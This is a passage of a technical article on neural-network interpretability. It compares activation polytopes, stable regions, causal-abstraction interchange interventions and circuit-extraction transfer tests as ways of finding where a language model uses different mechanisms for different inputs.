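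In practice, researchers record whether each neuron's value is positive or negative and treat a change of sign as an edge. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for smooth activation functions. The resulting strings of signs can still be compared, but a string no longer determines the formula the network computes. The edge is then a convention, because nothing special happens to the computation when an input crosses it.

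### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues asked whether activation regions, which they call polytopes after their flat-sided shape, could be the basic unit for describing what a network has learned. Their proposed unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes rather than a single one, because two neighbours differ in one neuron and usually transform their inputs in almost the same way. They made three predictions and tested them all on the image classifier InceptionV1. They also tested the first on the language model GPT-2.

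Black and colleagues' first prediction was that when a neuron or direction responds to unrelated things, each meaning has its own group of polytopes. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. They grouped internal states by similarity and found that most groups had a single recognizable theme, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping by spline code alone also worked, although the code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly they respond.

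Black and colleagues count this prediction as supported, but the same experiments weaken the case for polytopes. The directions that a standard technique found in GPT-2's internal states also had mostly one meaning each, so polytopes weren't needed to separate the meanings in those cases.

The second prediction was that edges are denser between inputs with different meanings. To measure density, Black and colleagues counted the digits that differ between the spline codes of two images and divided by the distance between the images' internal states. The density was higher for images from different classes than for images from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

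Research on how networks change during training also gives evidence that the density of edges carries information about the task, though a single edge may carry none. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that late in training the edges move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links the falling density of edges around data points to weight decay, a training penalty on large connection weights.

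The third prediction held only in part. Multiplying an internal state by a growing factor eventually changes the predicted class, and Black and colleagues expected this to happen where edges are dense. They did find dense edges when they scaled a state down towards zero, but when they scaled it up, the class often changed in areas with few edges. Searching only for dense edges would miss those changes.

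### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) test how a model's output responds to gradual changes in its internal state, without examining individual neurons. Unlike typed prompts, internal states can vary continuously, so a researcher can construct one halfway between two others and patch it into the model.

They run two prompts and store the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position. Call these states *A* and *B*. They then run the first prompt again, replace its state with a mixture of the two, and measure

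*d*(α) = ‖*F*(*A*) − *F*(*A* + α(*B* − *A*))‖

where *F* is the residual stream after the last layer and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. At α = 0 the model runs normally, and at α = 1 it has the second prompt's state in place of the first's. The team computed *d* at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided it by *d*(1), so every curve runs from 0 to 1.

In one pair of prompts, both began with "The house at the end of the street was", and one ended with "very" and the other with "in". Between the first prompt and the second, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, meaning zones of a model's internal state within which small changes barely alter the output. When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which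 they take to mean that both prompts lie in one region.

They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve had a steeper jump in larger models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump sharpened during training. Patching after the seventh layer instead of the first made the curve smoother but left a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

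They don't explain the exception. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) finds that internal states cluster mainly by token type in Gemma and more by meaning in Llama. That difference may be related to the exception, but the paper studies clusters of states, not the response to a gradual change.

To compare the two kinds of region, Janiak and colleagues counted sign changes in the gates of Qwen2-0.5B's MLP neurons. A gate is a value that scales its neuron's contribution. Moving from one prompt's state to the other's typically crossed a single boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. The count covers only the 4,864 gates in the last layer and compares only the two endpoints, so it misses gates that switched and switched back. The real number of edges crossed must be at least as high and is probably much higher.

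It is less clear how closely stable regions correspond to meaning. Janiak and colleagues sorted the prompt pairs by the maximum slope of their curves. Pairs with gentle curves consistently shared their last token, while pairs with very steep curves had different last tokens. They present this as evidence that similar prompts share a region, but many of the gentle pairs had little in common beyond a final "the" or a comma. The experiment replaces the state only at the last position and after just one layer, before the model has combined the token much with its context. The regions may therefore partly reflect which token comes last. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

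### What later experiments found

Heimersheim and Mendel first reported these flat stretches in *Interim research report* (2024), a study of GPT-2, and called them activation plateaus. They suggested that the plateaus result from the model correcting errors. A network that represents many concepts in a limited number of dimensions gets some interference between them, so it would benefit from suppressing small disturbances. Plateaus alone don't prove this explanation, because any model that answers correctly despite minor variations in its input should have some.

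*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the plateaus. They found that each layer makes the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. They then froze one type of component at a time by fixing its output to its average over all the steps from one prompt to the other. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention blocks changed little. Softmax could in principle produce a plateau too, but it wasn't needed in these examples.

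Their work also connects stable regions to activation regions. They recorded which neurons were positive at each step and counted the changes, adjusting for the size of the step. The density of changes rose moderately where the output jumped, but didn't rise for pairs whose output had no plateau. Sign changes in GPT-2 Large are therefore moderately denser at a stable boundary, though many more happen elsewhere without a visible effect on the output.

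Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that a push towards another real state affects the output more than a push in a random direction. They later became less confident in that result because a better baseline might explain much of the difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the question with a different measurement. They constructed candidate directions for particular concepts from pairs of contrasting prompts and compared pushes along one direction with pushes along a mixture of two. In their model, the effect depends on

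(|*a*|ᵖ + |*b*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *a* and *b* are the components of the push along the two directions. If *p* is 2 and the directions are at right angles, only the length of the push matters. If *p* is 4, an even mixture counts for only 84% as much as an equally long push along one direction. The measured *p* was above 2. Stable regions therefore extend less far along directions that carry a meaning than along mixtures of them. According to an accompanying post of the same title, random directions don't show the effect.

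Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest confirmation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, which tested newer models (Llama 3 and 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated one internal state towards another and measured how fast the state a few layers later changed. It changed slowly when the rotated state was near one that came from real text and quickly in between, so each state from real text sat in a basin with a barrier around it.

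Pairs of artificial states with similar statistics had no such barrier. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair with probability 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the comparison.

This partly conflicts with an earlier paper, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which found no plateaus around artificial states. Finlayson and colleagues find that artificial states lie in a basin, but share it with one another. The two teams built their artificial states differently and used different models and measurements, so both results may be right. Both teams found that models treat states from real text differently from artificial ones. A researcher who maps boundaries with artificial states may therefore find boundaries that no prompt would reach.

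Finlayson and colleagues also show that the basins affect what the model does. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers lay in separate basins along one direction. Moving the state into the refusal basin at the first token of the answer made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. English, Chinese and Greek text each had their own basin too. To switch the model from English to Chinese, the team adjusted how strongly they pushed the state at each token so that it landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text, 6.61% of the model's most likely next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.18% when the team used the best fixed strength.

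Two limits matter for a tester. Some of the experiments removed nearly all the context, leaving little for attention to do. Finlayson and colleagues also expect a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as the same token in slightly different contexts, and a tester has to compare such states to locate a boundary precisely.

### Too fine, or too close to the output

Activation regions are too fine to be mechanisms. A ReLU network applies the same formula to all inputs in a region, but the only difference between two regions may be whether a single neuron with almost no influence is active. In Qwen2-0.5B, replacing one prompt's state with another's at a single position flips hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone. If a tester used these patterns as input classes, almost every prompt would have its own class, so no test could stand for any other input. Merging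 similar patterns into larger groups would help, but someone has to choose how similar they must be, because the geometry doesn't determine a threshold.

Stable regions are coarse enough to be input classes, but researchers find them by looking for changes in the output or in a state close to it. Suppose a model recalls the answer to one multiplication and works out the answer to another, and both routes produce the same final state. Then *d*(1) would be 0, and the relative distance that Janiak and colleagues plot would be undefined. In practice the final state holds hundreds of numbers and may contain traces of the route even when the predicted word is the same. But these traces may be too small to produce a jump, so the method can miss a mechanism boundary, just as comparing shipping fees misses the edge at 50 kg.

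It can also flag a boundary where the mechanism stays the same. A model might use the same procedure to look up the next word after "very" and after "in", but retrieve different words. The output would still jump, as it does for `kg // 10`. Measuring at a middle layer, as Finlayson and colleagues do, makes the method less dependent on the final output, but the basins they identify still correspond to visible differences such as refusal or language. To tell a change of procedure from a change of content, a researcher has to intervene on the network's parts and compare the effects on each side of the boundary.

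## When two inputs share a mechanism

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system carries out a simpler algorithm. A network implements an algorithm on a set of inputs if an intervention that patches the parts of the network aligned with the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing those variables in the algorithm. Two inputs share a mechanism if the same algorithm passes this test on a set containing both. A mechanism boundary lies between similar inputs that need different algorithms.

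In this theory, an algorithm consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z* computes *P* = *X* + *Y* and then *P* + *Z*. Another computes *P* = *Y* + *Z* and then *X* + *P*. You can distinguish them by changing *P* partway through the computation, but not by comparing their outputs, because both give the same sum for every input.

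### One swap by hand

Take 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 as the base input and 3 + 9 + 5 = 17 as the source. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives *P* the value it has on the source. If *P* is *X* + *Y*, the intervention changes it from 6 to 12 and the output becomes 12 + 8 = 20, which is not the sum of either input.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) compare seven algorithms that differ only in what *P* holds. Each gives its own prediction for this swap.

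| *P* holds | Base value | Source value | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 4 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| *Y* | 2 | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| *Z* | 8 | 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| *X* + *Y* | 6 | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 10 | 14 | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| *X* + *Z* | 12 | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 14 | 17 | 17 |

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, by patching the part that supposedly holds *P* from the source run into the base run. An answer of 20 supports *X* + *Y*, and an answer of 18 supports *Y* + *Z*. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted:

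IIA = swaps where the patched network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tried

Pîslar and colleagues measure faithfulness with IIA. If IIA is 100% over all pairs in a set of inputs, the network implements the algorithm on that set, at least with respect to *P*.

Some swaps are weak tests. With 3 + 9 + 8 as the source, *X* + *Y* and *X* + *Y* + *Z* both predict 20, so the swap can't distinguish them. If *P* has the same value on both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change, so a patch that has no effect also passes.

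### Finding where a variable is stored

A network rarely keeps a quantity like *P* in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search, the method that Pîslar and colleagues use, looks for *k* directions in the network's internal state that together hold the variable. Patching along these directions gives the state

*h*′ = *h*_b + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b)

where *h*_b and *h*_s are the states on the base and source inputs, and the columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the base state's components along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts *R* until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts, as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

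### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then searched every layer for each of the seven candidates, using 256 directions in the residual stream across the whole prompt. Searches with 64 and 128 directions gave similar results.

Up to layer 4, the network holds *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately, and swapping any one of them works as predicted. By layer 11 it has finished the sum, and only *X* + *Y* + *Z* fits. This last candidate also fits perfectly at every earlier layer, but that only shows that the 256 directions carry everything that determines the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

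Between these layers, none of the other six candidates fits well. *X* + *Y* fits better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at *Y* can use *X* but not *Z*.

An intermediate IIA of, say, 70% is hard to interpret. The network might hold *X* + *Y* for some inputs and something else for others, with a mechanism boundary between them, or it might hold a blurred version of *X* + *Y* for every input, with no boundary. Pîslar and colleagues favour the first explanation. The pattern of failed swaps can help to decide between the two. If 30% of pairs among 1,000 inputs failed at random, the largest group in which every swap worked would have only about 25 members, so a much larger group would mean the failures have some structure.

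### Sorting inputs by algorithm

To find such groups, Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each candidate algorithm. Every input is a node, so the graph for the arithmetic task has 1,000 nodes. Either input in a pair can be the base, so each pair allows two swaps. The edge between the two inputs has weight 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a group is the average weight over all its pairs.

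They then choose a faithfulness threshold λ and assign inputs to algorithms greedily:

1. For each algorithm, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they connect to the others in its graph.
2. Go down this list and add each input to the algorithm's group if the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Give the largest group to its algorithm and remove those inputs from all the graphs.
4. Repeat until no algorithm can take any more inputs. The trivial model gets the rest.

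In an example with eight inputs and λ = 0.4, one algorithm explains five inputs, whose ten pairs have a total weight of 4.5. The other three have no edges between them in the second algorithm's graph, so they stay unexplained. The result explains 62% of the inputs at 45% faithfulness.

The result is a combined causal model, which applies a different algorithm to each group of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical network that adds *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, adds *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when *X* is larger. The combined model is a program with two `if` statements, and its groups are what a tester would call input classes. The network has mechanism boundaries between *X* = 3 and 4 and between *X* = 6 and 7, although it always outputs the correct sum.

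The groups found by the greedy method don't have to be this tidy. The method returns a list of inputs for each algorithm and doesn't require neighbouring inputs to be in the same group. Pîslar and colleagues report the sizes of their groups but not what the members have in common, so their experiments show that a partition can be computed, but not where its boundaries are.

### Explaining more inputs or explaining them better

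The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs it assigns to anything other than the trivial model. Strength trades off against faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If every input is assigned to *X* + *Y* instead, the combined model has full strength, but many swaps fail.

For the arithmetic task, Pîslar and colleagues examined layer 7 with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations explained more inputs than the candidates in them did alone. This was true of combining *X* or *Y* with *X* + *Y*, and of combining *Z* with *Y* + *Z* or *X* + *Z*. The combination of all the candidates explained the most inputs. At 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage.

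The second task was to evaluate logical expressions of the form

OP₁(OP₂(*X*) B OP₃(*Y*))

where *X* and *Y* are true or false, each OP either negates its argument or leaves it alone, and B is "and" or "or". That gives 64 inputs. A network could work from the inside out, or it could first apply OP₁ to each part using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not *X* and *Y*)" into "*X* or not *Y*". The candidates for *P* were the intermediate values of these two procedures.

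At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, no single algorithm explained more than about half of the inputs. Combining OP₂(*X*) with either *X* or OP₂ raised the share to 75%. Combining OP₂ with OP₁(OP₂(*X*)), a value from the De Morgan procedure, raised it to 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, each algorithm alone explained all 64 inputs.

The boundaries depend on the threshold. At 0.8, one algorithm covers every input, so there is no boundary, while at 1 the same algorithm doesn't cover at least half of the inputs.

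The logic results are weaker evidence than they seem, because so many swaps predict no change. Suppose *P* is OP₂(*X*). On 32 of the 64 inputs, the rest of the expression already settles the answer, as in "*P* and false". A patch that did nothing would pass every swap among those 32, which is half of the inputs at perfect faithfulness. Of the other 32, half share the same value of *X*, so adding *X* as a second candidate would bring the total to 75%. Over all pairs, such a patch would have an IIA of about 75%, not far below the lowest threshold. Only the 88% figure above is clearly higher than such a patch could reach. The real patches may have had an effect, but we can't tell from the other figures. The arithmetic task is a better test, since a patch that did nothing would perfectly explain only 10% of its inputs with any one of the six informative candidates.

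### Describing the groups

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a step that helps locate the boundaries. They build a similar graph, connecting two inputs only if the swap works in both directions, and search for a group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group. If the classifier succeeds, the group reflects a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

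They first tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". Early in the computation, they found directions that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The graph split the inputs by whether "*A* and *B*" was true, apparently because these directions held only *C*, which equals the answer whenever "*A* and *B*" is false. If they held exactly *C*, and *A*, *B* and *C* were independent coin flips, 13 in 16 swaps (81%) would work, close to the measured 78%. Repeating the procedure on "*A* and *B*" recovered the rest of the algorithm.

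This example also shows that interchangeability alone doesn't sort inputs into classes. Consider three inputs:

| Input | *A* and *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| first | true | true |
| second | false | true |
| third | false | false |

If the patch moves only *C*, the first and second inputs can be swapped, and so can the second and third, but not the first and third. The second input could be grouped with either of the others, and the search method determines which.

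Li and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model, finds an item in a list of ten by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The inputs that position explained well were mostly questions about the first three items or the last one, and position did not explain how the model found items in the middle of the list. A classifier that used only the item's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used the model's internal features reached 98%.

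Inputs can also form a group merely because they have the same answer. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for directions that hold the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping London for Chicago should leave the answer as English, so a patch that had no effect would also pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not represent language in general. The groups are therefore no evidence that the model handles English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities by different mechanisms.

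Averages can also hide exceptions. In a group of 200 inputs, a single member that fails every swap lowers the IIA by only 1%. It would stay in the group under a 98% threshold, even though it is the kind of exception that one test per class would miss.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The most serious objection concerns the map between network and algorithm. Distributed alignment search rotates the internal state so that some of its coordinates match the algorithm's variables, swaps those coordinates and rotates the state back. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and any reversible map would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their proof has five premises:

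- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The sum of three numbers shows why these premises are enough. Each input produces a different state, so the map can recover the input 4 + 2 + 8 from its state. It can then store *P* = 6 in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a swap changes the 6 to 12, the reverse map needs a state that makes the network answer 20, and the third premise guarantees that one exists. Because the addition happens in the map, every swap works as predicted even if the network never computed *X* + *Y*.

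Sutter and colleagues consider the premises reasonable. They show that the second holds almost surely for untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The proof only shows that such a map exists, so experiments also tested whether training can find one. In the first task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. IIA fell sharply in the third layer when the maps were rotations, but it was almost perfect in every layer with flexible non-linear maps, so it no longer showed where the network stores each variable. A non-linear map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

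The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps fitted the same algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also fitted it, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. The experiments go further than the proof, which assumes a network that solves the task.

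A simple map may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated way, but a complex map may find a variable that the network doesn't store. A complex map could therefore hide a real mechanism boundary from a tester by fitting the same algorithm to both sides.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is that the map must be restricted. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, such as linear maps. They connect the issue to an old philosophical argument that if any map counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They also note that a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained on the four-vector task.

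Whether linear maps are enough for language models is an open question. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but smaller networks do store some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence of non-linear storage and advise deciding case by case whether linear maps are enough. In their experiments, the fit of linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely than the fit of non-linear maps did, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

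Testing the map on new inputs offers some protection against memorization, because a map that has found a variable the network uses should still work on them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its IIA was low. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline for how much the map can achieve by itself.

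Even linear maps can invent a mechanism, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Suppose one number in the network's state, *g*, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another, *n*, makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Both words are singular, so *n* is −1 for each, and the network never uses *g* to choose the verb. Now describe the state by the coordinates

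*u* = *g*, *v* = *n* − 2*g*

For "man", *u* = −1 and *v* = 1. Replacing *u* with the value from "woman" gives *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, which translates back to *g* = 1 and *n* = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives *n* = −5, and the verb stays singular. Both swaps fit an algorithm in which women take plural verbs, but the network does not use such an algorithm. The team found a linear map with this effect in the language model Pythia-1B.

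They found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed algorithm stores whether the last digits carry a one. They do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so replacing the first sum's stored value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map of two dimensions made the swaps work. When the team removed those two dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%, which suggests that the model doesn't need them to add, unless other components made up for the loss. The same kind of map could also link the carry to changes other than 10, even though a carry from the last digits always changes the answer by 10.

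The team proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so the searches by Pîslar and colleagues can have the same problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

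### What a mechanism boundary depends on

A mechanism boundary exists only relative to a level of description, a set of candidate algorithms and a tolerance for failed swaps. The level of description includes the part of the network under study and the kind of map that connects that part to the algorithm. In GPT-2 small, all 1,000 sums appear to share a mechanism at layer 4, where the network still represents the three numbers separately, but not at layer 7. If the description is only "computes the sum", the trivial model fits every input at every layer, so there are no boundaries.

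The choice of candidate mechanisms matters because several may fit the same input. In the logic task, one combination explained 48 of the 64 inputs perfectly and another explained 56, so both perfectly explain at least 40 of the same inputs. The boundaries found with the two combinations need not coincide. A mechanism that nobody has proposed can show up only as a group of unexplained inputs, and those inputs may not share a mechanism.

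A developer who says that two prompts share a mechanism has to name the algorithm, the part of the network, the permitted maps and the tolerance, because changing any of them can put the prompts in different classes. In ordinary code, a tester can read the branches from a log without making any of these choices. Activation regions don't require candidate algorithms either, but they are too fine to serve as input classes.

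## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Unlike causal abstraction, circuit extraction can compare inputs before anyone has proposed an algorithm. Researchers can extract a circuit from each of two groups of inputs and see whether the circuits differ. But a difference alone doesn't show that a mechanism boundary lies between the groups, because a network often contains several circuits that can perform the same task, and the extraction method may return a different one each time. A transfer test gives better evidence by checking whether a circuit found on one group also explains the model's behavior on the other.

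### Extracting a circuit

Circuit extraction starts from the full graph of a model's components, which has 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the task might be to complete "When Ana and Tom reached the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Ana. Researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted copy that replaces the second "Tom" with "Eve", so that both Ana and Tom are plausible answers.

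Patching each edge from one prompt to the other would show how much it matters, but every edge would need its own run. A common shortcut called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates all the effects together:

score of an edge = change in its value between the two prompts × average gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the edge's value. EAP-IG averages it over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. Researchers then average each edge's score over all prompts in a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges, for example the top 5%.

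To check how well such a circuit explains the model, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. *G* is the full model, *C* is the model with every edge outside the circuit set to its value on the corrupted prompt, and ∅ is the model with all edges set that way. If *m* is 3 for the full model, −1 for ∅ and 2.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. It exceeds 1 if the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than ∅.

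### What averaging hides

Averaging the scores treats every prompt as an example of the same computation. Suppose the network uses mechanism A on some prompts in a dataset and mechanism B on others, and the method keeps the two highest-scoring of four edges.

| Edge | Score on A prompts | Score on B prompts | Average if half are B | Average if 5% are B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7.6 |
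| *q* | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| *r* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal numbers of A and B prompts, the method keeps *p* and *q*. The resulting circuit works on every prompt, but it doesn't show that *p* and *q* never work together. Similarly, a log that merged the lines run for all the shop's parcels wouldn't show that each parcel takes only one path. If only 5% of the prompts use B, the method keeps *p* and *r*, and mechanism B disappears from the circuit. The circuit's overall faithfulness could still be about 0.95, since it fails on so few prompts.

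Rai and colleagues found that real circuits merge in this way. They used four tasks: the name task above, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and a box task such as "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit extracted from addition prompts scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task. A circuit extracted from box prompts scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

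A single circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

A mechanism is harder to recover when only a small group of inputs uses it. When Rai and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small using a mix of name and sequence prompts, the resulting circuit explained the name task as well as a dedicated circuit only if name prompts made up at least 40% of the data.

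The circuits don't always merge. With EAP, a cruder way of estimating the scores, the mixture of addition and box prompts gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the box task.

### The transfer test

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the number of people or items, the wording, the position of the answer or the kind of name. For each pair of variants that differ in one respect, they extracted a circuit from each and tried it on the other:

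shortfall = score of the variant's own circuit − score of the other variant's circuit

Both scores come from the same test prompts. The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the choice of test prompts alone would produce, which was typically about 0.06. The tests covered 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
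| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly describe that task.

One of the largest failures was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on lists of eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit extracted from those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit extracted from first-box questions scored 0.27. The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on first-box questions, but its results table gives 0.80.

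In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, so the pair counts as transferring one way. Only a score that is too low fails the test, so 1.22 passes, even though it is about as far from the full model's score of 1 as 0.80 is.

### Why failure in both directions is stronger evidence

Suppose circuit A works on both groups of inputs, but circuit B works only on the group it was found on. There may be a boundary between the groups, either because A's mechanism does everything B's does and more, or because the two mechanisms overlap. Or the network may use one mechanism for both groups, which the method recovered more completely from A's prompts. This one-way result is consistent with all three possibilities.

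If neither circuit works on the other group, each lacks something that the other group needs, so neither is just a more complete version of the other. This makes a boundary more likely. Seven pairs met this condition.

| Pair | Model | Shortfalls in the two directions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, letters | GPT-2 small | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Names, letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.03 |
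| Names, letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08, 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Three people, added sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.05 |
| First box, eighth box | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39, 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Third box, eighth box | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54, 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Fourth box, eighth box | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.05 |

Some of these results are fragile. The smaller shortfall for the fourth and eighth boxes is barely above the level expected by chance. For the third and eighth boxes, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, close to the full model's score. It failed only because the third-box circuit scored 1.08, above the full model.

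The change from names to letters, as in "Person X", is the most convincing case because it failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it also did so when Rai and colleagues measured each edge's effect by direct ablation instead of estimating it. With EAP in Llama-3.1-8B, however, it failed in only one direction.

A failure in both directions shows that the groups depend on different parts of the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses two algorithms. The model may read names and letters with different components and then apply the same rule to decide who receives the ball.

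### Grouping prompts by their scores

The transfer test can only compare groups that someone has already chosen. To find groups automatically, Rai and colleagues added a clustering step before extraction:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marks to 20 numbers.
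4. Group prompts with similar numbers and extract a circuit from each group.

On mixtures of tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no access to the labels. On the seven pairs above, all of the name-task prompts and 87 to 99% of the box-task prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits from different groups clearly explained different variants. With random splits, this happened in two pairs.

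On the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random splits. The within-task tests also gave the method the correct number of variants in advance, which a tester looking for unknown mechanisms wouldn't know. When the method had to choose the number itself, it typically made ten groups where there were only two or three variants.

The method can also separate prompts that don't need separate circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, it put almost all the prompts from one sequence variant in their own group, even though circuits transferred in both directions between all three variants. A boundary based on score patterns therefore may not show up in the transfer test.

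### Circuits for single prompts

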